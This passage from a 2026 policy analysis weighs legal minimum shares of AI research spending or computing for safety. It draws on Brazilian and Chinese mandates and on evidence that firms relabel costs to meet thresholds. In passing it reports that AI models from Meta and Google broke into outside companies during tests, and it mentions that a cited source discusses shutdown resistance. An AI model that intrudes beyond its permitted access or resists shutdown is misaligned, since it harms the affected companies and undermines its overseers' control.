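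Insurers could demand tests and safeguards before covering a developer, but the market may be too new for that. Pravda.Ru's *Anthropic S-1 Warns of AI Existential Risks and Shutdown Resistance*, a weak source on its own, reports that Anthropic warned investors that insurers have no history of AI losses to work from and may not offer enough coverage. A developer without insurance bears more of its own losses, which gives it some reason for caution, but no underwriter checks its work.

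Anthropic might have timed some of its announcements with investors in mind. It submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June (Anthropic, 2026), and its shares began trading on 19 November. A serious breach during those months could have spoiled the share sale. But delaying new models also hurts the company. More than 80 per cent of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, and it warned that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less cautious rivals.

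The share price doesn't show which concern mattered more to investors. The shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of Amodei's essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, so index funds had to buy it whatever they thought of the delay. Outside shareholders also can't easily vote for more or less safety spending, because Anthropic gave its founders' company 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake in Anthropic can appoint most of its board.

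OpenAI also paused training, although it had postponed its own listing until 2027, so a company can pause without an imminent share sale. The incidents themselves are a simpler explanation for what both companies did in August, and news of one company's failure also affected the other. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, critics noted that Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's earliest incident had gone unnoticed since April. The letter put political pressure on a developer without a statute behind it.

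### Separating the law from the incidents

Anthropic disclosed its incidents on 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI and three days before the European Commission could fine developers under the AI Act. If a developer's accounts ever show that safety spending rose from August, the total alone won't show whether enforcement or the incidents caused the rise. Even a change that appears voluntary may be partly due to the law, since a company may act early to avoid a fine or influence the next law.

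Comparing companies might help separate the effect of the law from that of publicity, because the Commission's powers began on one date while the disclosures were spread out. Meta reported an intrusion by one of its models on 5 August. On 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had asked about it, Google reported that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. If Google added staff to contain its agents only after the newspaper's inquiry, publicity would be a better explanation than the EU's powers. But an increase in early August could be a reaction to either the law or OpenAI's news. Google may also have started work privately in May.

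Comparing a developer's spending with its own earlier budget would better test the incidents' effect. A budget for the second half of 2026 approved before 21 July would already include expected spending on EU duties, which managers had known about for two years. Any later increase would mostly reflect surprises, such as the incidents or unexpectedly strict questions from Brussels. The comparison would not measure the law's effect, because most of that would already be in the budget.

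A researcher could estimate the law's effect by adding a third topic, the containment of agents, to the earlier comparison of hiring for manipulation and interpretability. The incidents made containment urgent. Interpretability hiring is again the baseline for expected growth. The staff numbers in this table are invented.

| Topic | Required by the Code | Involved in the incidents | Staff, July 2026 | Staff, July 2027 | Expected with 30% growth | Extra staff |
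|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | No | Indirectly | 50 | 65 | 65 | 0 |
| Manipulation | Yes | No | 20 | 30 | 26 | 4 |
| Containing agents during tests | Partly | Yes | 40 | 100 | 52 | 48 |

The four extra people working on manipulation would be the best estimate of enforcement's effect on that topic. The 48 working on containment would combine the effects of the incidents and the Commission's questions about them. Crowding out could distort the interpretability baseline here too. The incidents could also distort it, because Anthropic has used interpretability methods to investigate why its models misbehaved. If the incidents increased interpretability staff, the estimates for the other topics would be too low. The comparison would also miss any changes the Code had caused before July 2026.

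How long a shift lasts could provide more evidence. In the spring, Anthropic's engineers mostly returned to their old work within about three months, once they had met the company's criteria, whereas the EU's duty to update Model Reports recurs. If containment teams shrank by mid-2027 while manipulation teams kept their staff, that would suggest the incidents had only a temporary effect and the law had a more lasting one. Researchers would need monthly records of staff and chip allocations to detect this, and embedded evaluators could keep these records if developers gave them enough access.

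## Proposals to fix a minimum share of research spending for safety

The EU and state laws, like the voluntary changes of 2026, let developers decide how much to spend on safety. A spending floor would require them to devote at least a set share of their research money or computing power to safety. Scientists have urged developers to adopt such a floor since 2023, and a detailed proposal for a legally required one appeared in 2026.

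### One third of the budget

The best-known figure comes from Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in final form in *Science* in May 2024. They called on major technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research and development budgets into safety and ethical use. They cited estimates that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications concern safety.

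Bengio and colleagues did not work out what the necessary safety research would cost, so their one-third share of research spending is better read as a statement of priority than as an estimate of need. They described that share as comparable to what companies spend on capabilities, which would be true only if another third went to something else, such as product work.

Their broad definition of safety includes interpretability, robustness, tests for dangerous capabilities, oversight of models that produce false but convincing answers, bias reduction, and defending society against influence operations and cyberattacks. A developer could meet much of a one-third minimum by spending on bias and fraud, without doing much work on loss of control.

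In October 2023, the month the paper first appeared, scientists from China and the West met for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the meeting, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). The participants asked leading developers for a "minimum spending commitment" of one third of their AI research and development on safety. They also asked governments to fund academic and non-profit research on safety and governance in at least the same proportion, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. All four conveners also signed the *Science* paper, so the two documents are not independent support for the figure.

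Neither group asked for a law to enforce the share. Bengio and colleagues did want many other measures to be compulsory, including incident reports and access for outside auditors from the start of a model's development. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that the researchers urged companies to spend a third of their research budgets on safety, but wanted governments to mandate legal liability for harms that companies could foresee and prevent. They expected liability to give companies a reason to invest in safety, and left the amount to the companies.

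The one-third figure was less prominent afterwards. The summary of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the group's meeting in Venice, covers emergency preparedness, independent audits and verification research, but does not include a spending share.

### A legal floor on computing power

*How to pace the US frontier* was published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. It proposes that the US government enforce minimum shares for how developers use their computing power, with at least 70 per cent for serving outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research. That would leave up to 5 per cent for making models more capable. Developers could also meet the safety minimum by donating computing power to non-profit organisations. The authors call the proposals tentative and say they spent most of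 a week on them.

The AI Futures Project's proposal is mainly meant to slow capability research, so it differs from the one-third figure in purpose as well as size. It would give safety five-sixths of all research computing, while a developer that spent a third of its research budget on safety could still spend two-thirds on capabilities.

Its most original idea, which it credits to the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, is to require developers to publish this research, so that auditors would not have to separate safety research from capability research. Auditors would instead check that the developer had published the results and, with some approved exceptions, the code. A developer that used this computing power to improve its models would pay the full cost and share the benefit with all its competitors.

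The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, proposes a conditional shift of resources instead of a fixed share. If developers automated AI research to a degree that posed severe risks, policy would encourage them to move resources from the riskiest activities to safety research, protecting society or serving customers. This would require nothing of developers while the risk is low, but somebody would have to set the threshold and notice when a developer crossed it.

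### What the floors would cost

Anthropic has published one rough baseline, estimating in September 2026 that about 6 per cent of its research computing power went to safety (Gan 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). The estimate is unaudited, relies on best-effort labels and covers a single week, with no evidence that the week was typical.

The table applies that share to Anthropic's computing costs for the first half of 2026, which Financial Express puts at $8.95 billion. It counts as research the $5.93 billion that Tom's Hardware estimates did not go to serving customers. It leaves out salaries.

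| Rule | Applies to | Safety computing | Multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated share, 6% | Research computing | $0.36 billion | 1 |
| One third | Research computing | $1.98 billion | 5.6 |
| AI Futures Project, lowest pilot, 5% | All computing | $0.45 billion | 1.3 |
| AI Futures Project, highest pilot, 20% | All computing | $1.79 billion | 5.0 |
| AI Futures Project, full floor, 25% | All computing | $2.24 billion | 6.3 |

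A 5 per cent floor would hardly bind Anthropic, so the duty to publish would matter more than the amount. The AI Futures Project wants to start at 5 per cent because the harm would be small even if developers spent all of it on capabilities. The one-third rule would require more than five times the estimated safety spending. If the research total stayed the same, computing for everything else would fall by 29 per cent.

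IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss* cites a report that Anthropic has committed at least $265.6 billion to cloud services, computing and infrastructure through June 2030. A quarter of that is about $66 billion.

OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, including costs other than computing. A third of that is $6.4 billion, or almost half of the company's revenue that year. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what share went to safety, but if it was also about 6 per cent, the company would have had to spend another $5.2 billion on safety to reach a third. That is about 13 times the largest fine that the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models would have allowed on that revenue, so enforcing a minimum this high would require much heavier penalties.

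Money does not turn into knowledge at a constant rate either. Gan's economic model assumes that half of the usual progress in safety happens without dedicated computing power, for example by studying models already in use, and that the rest has diminishing returns:

speed of safety learning = ½ + ½ × √(safety's share of computing ÷ 5%)

In this model, safety research starts with 5 per cent of all computing power and capability research with 50 per cent. Giving safety a third of the two combined would raise its share to 18.3 per cent. The developer would then use 3.7 times as much computing power for safety but learn roughly 46 per cent faster. Gan chose the formula rather than estimating it from data, but some diminishing returns are likely when a budget grows this fast.

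A floor also leaves open whether the computing power comes from customers, who would lose services now, or from capability research, which would delay better models. In Gan's baseline, taking it from customers does less harm if a finished frontier model could use all the freed chips to serve them. Taking it from capability research does less harm once that research uses more than about 64 per cent of computing, because each cut then causes less delay. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 per cent of its computing costs in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that capability research should give up the computing power. But the 73 per cent includes free users and internal use, so the true research share may be below 64 per cent.

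### Reaching a ratio without doing more

A developer can meet a minimum safety share by raising safety spending, cutting other research, or both. Suppose an honest developer spends 60 of its 1,000 research budget on safety and 940 on other research. It could reach a one-third share by cutting other research to 667 and raising safety to 333. It could also leave other research at 940 and add 410 of new money to safety, for a total of 1,410.

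A dishonest developer could meet a one-third minimum without changing anyone's work. If it spent 60 units of a 1,000-unit research budget on safety, it could relabel another 100 units of existing work as safety and move 520 units of capability work from the research budget to product engineering. It would then report 160 units for safety out of 480, exactly a third. A law would therefore have to define research as carefully as it defined safety.

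### Spending mandates in Brazil and China

Brazil avoids part of this problem by basing its research mandates on revenue. Its oil contracts require producers to spend 1 per cent of a field's gross revenue on research and development if the field's output is large enough to attract an extra government levy. Under the older contracts, a company can spend up to half of the money in its own laboratories, and the rest goes to universities and institutes accredited by the oil regulator. A law of 2000 also requires electricity companies to spend about 1 per cent of net revenue, which distributors divide between research and energy efficiency.

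Companies report what they spent, and the regulators can reject items that do not qualify. Revenue is easier to check than a research budget because tax authorities and investors already have reasons to check it. But revenue would be a poor guide to what a frontier developer can afford. A rule reserving one third of research computing for safety would have taken about 12 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 and nearly half of OpenAI's in 2025. A rule like Brazil's, set at 1 per cent of revenue, would have required $163 million from Anthropic, less than half of what it probably already spent on safety computing.

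The Brazilian rules do not show whether a minimum raises total research spending. Petrobras, the state-controlled company that produces most of the country's oil, had its own large research centre decades before the clause existed, so part of the money it is allowed to spend in-house could have paid for projects it would have run anyway. The required sum also rises and falls with oil prices and output, regardless of the quality of the projects available. Electricity companies built up unspent research money, and a 2021 law let the government use some of it to hold down electricity bills.

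China requires companies in mining, construction, hazardous chemicals and other dangerous industries to set money aside for work safety, though mostly not for research. Under the 2022 rules, the rate for makers of hazardous chemicals falls from 4.5 per cent on the first 10 million yuan of revenue to 0.2 per cent on revenue above 1 billion. A company with revenue of 2 billion yuan sets aside about 9.4 million, less than 0.5 per cent of its revenue.

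The money pays for protective equipment, inspections, training and emergency drills. Companies must account for it separately, which makes it harder to divert but does not show whether they would have bought the equipment anyway. An equivalent rule for AI would probably pay for security engineers and for monitoring models in use. That could prevent harm, but a developer could comply without learning anything new about how to align a model.

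### Chinese firms at the threshold

A Chinese tax break provides better evidence on relabelling than any mandate does. Qualifying high-tech companies pay 15 per cent tax on profits instead of 25, and one condition is spending a minimum share of sales on research. After a reform in 2008, that minimum was 3 per cent for the largest companies, 4 per cent for medium-sized ones and 6 per cent for those with sales below 50 million yuan.

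Companies just below the threshold have a strong incentive to reach it. A company with sales of 1 billion yuan, profits of 100 million and research spending of 25 million, 5 million short of the minimum, keeps 75 million after tax. If it spends another 5 million on research that earns nothing, its profit falls to 95 million, but it keeps about 81 million after tax. If it reclassifies 5 million of office costs as research, it keeps 85 million.

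In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (2021), Chen, Liu and colleagues used tax records and the change in the rules to separate real increases in research from the relabelling of other costs. Reported research spending bunched just above the thresholds, which would not happen if companies ignored the tax when setting their budgets. Other administrative costs dropped at the same points, which suggests that companies had reclassified some of them as research. Chen and colleagues fitted a model of companies' choices to these patterns and estimated that 24.2 per cent of reported research was relabelled.

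The other findings are more encouraging for a floor. Reported research rose significantly, and only part of the rise was relabelling. Chen and colleagues also found that a threshold works better than a tax credit when relabelling is common, probably because a credit pays for every relabelled yuan, while a threshold pays nothing for relabelling beyond the minimum. They judged the programme worthwhile if other companies gained even modestly from the research. Published safety research could easily meet that condition.

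At the Chinese rate of relabelling, a developer that reported a third of its research spending as safety would actually spend about a quarter on it, still four times Anthropic's estimated 6 per cent. The true share would probably be lower, because a Chinese company far below the threshold could ignore the tax break, while a legal minimum would bind developers however far below it they were. Safety research is also harder to distinguish from capability research than office rent is from research.

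### Training, prices and agents

Training that makes a model both safer and more capable is the hardest work to count. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some kinds of robustness improve as models grow, so a developer could argue that part of an ordinary scale-up was safety work. The AI Futures Project expects even legitimate safety research to advance capabilities. It projects that the 25 per cent of computing reserved for safety would advance them as much as another 5 per cent spent on capability research, doubling the effective capability effort.

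Publication reduces the incentive to exploit such work, but researchers might avoid testing the developer's newest models and production code because they would have to reveal them. The published work would then be less informative about the systems that pose the risk. The AI Futures Project suggests letting auditors approve redactions, provided that any capability gains are still published. Alternatively, it suggests keeping the research private and having auditors estimate how much the developer would gain from using the findings, then adjust the floor. This would require much of the judgement that publication was meant to avoid.

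Gan tests how spillovers affect a fixed share that a regulator sets before knowing how safety research works. In most of the cases, not knowing how productive the research is raises catastrophe risk only slightly, by at most 0.15 percentage points with the main budget. If safety work also advances capabilities, the increase can reach 5.9 points, because the regulator would have allowed for a delay that did not happen and could have required more safety work for the same loss of services.

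A developer could also change its reported safety share by changing its internal prices. Anthropic, for example, runs its computing power as one pool, so no invoice shows what a safety experiment cost. If safety researchers use 100,000 of a developer's 1,000,000 research chip-hours, they account for 10 per cent of computing costs at any uniform price. If the finance department charges them the short-term market price of $6 an hour and charges everyone else the $2 the developer pays under long contracts, their share rises to 25 per cent.

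A rule that counted chip-hours would prevent this, although the developer could still give the safety team its oldest chips. Counting operations instead would fix that. But any measure of computing power favours experiments that use a lot of it. If a safety team learned to run its evaluations with a tenth of the computing power, it would have to find a use for the other nine-tenths or its employer would break the rule.

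AI agents make a high minimum share easier to meet. Without them, a developer that had to do five times as much safety research would soon run out of qualified people. Agents can use almost any amount of computing power, but they could use it to run thousands of small variations on a familiar test. Publishing the results would cost the developer nothing, and auditors who checked only for publication would have to accept them.

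Lawmakers would also have to decide whether monitoring agents counts toward the safety share. If it did, and a second model watched every agent that writes code, the cost of monitoring, and with it the safety share, would grow with the number of agents. The AI Futures Project includes monitoring among the uses of safety computing, whereas the one-third proposal concerns research and development. Another of the AI Futures Project's options would stop developers from using models less than about nine months old for AI research. If safety research were exempt, developers would have even more reason to label as much work as possible safety research. One solution the project offers is to ban safety research outside the published allocation, which would make the minimum share a maximum as well.

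### A floor or a performance standard

Unlike a performance standard, a spending floor does not require a developer to achieve any particular result. The US limits on car emissions led suppliers such as Engelhard and a small competitor, Volvo, to do much of the research that made the limits achievable. A floor on General Motors' research spending would not have given them a reason to do that work. Under a performance standard, a developer that finds a cheap solution keeps the savings, and one that has spent heavily without solving the problem cannot sell its product.

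In the long run, the AI Futures Project itself prefers a risk standard to a spending floor. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the risk from each company's operations, and the government would cap that risk at, for example, a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per month. Developers would then have reason to withdraw a model they caught misbehaving, or to choose a safer but less efficient design. A spending floor gives them no reason to do either, because neither counts as research spending.

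Nobody has an instrument that measures such a risk, so the limit would rest on expert judgement, and developers would press the assessors to find their models safe. A hostile government could also use the limit to punish a company it disliked, which is harder with a compute share that applies to everyone. The AI Futures Project also concedes that a limit on near-term risk might do little for long-term alignment research. The strongest argument for a floor is therefore that it can fund work such as interpretability, for which no one can yet define a passing standard.

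The AI Futures Project argues that a constant share slows developers mostly at low capability levels, while extra time is most valuable later, when more capable models could help with alignment. Gan finds that safety computing should come early relative to customers' use, because knowledge gained early reduces all later danger. In the scenario with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the best constant share taken from customers' use, 14.8 per cent of computing, cuts the risk to 58 per cent. A schedule that starts above a third and falls to 5 per cent by the halfway point cuts it to 51 per cent with the same loss to customers.

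These percentages follow from assumed risks, so only the comparison between them is informative. One recommendation is about when to slow capability research and the other is about when to do safety research, so they conflict only if more capable models make safety research much more productive. In Gan's model, the productivity of safety research would have to more than triple during the period of rapid progress before it could make sense to hold safety computing back. Either way, a law that fixed the same share for every year would probably get the timing wrong.
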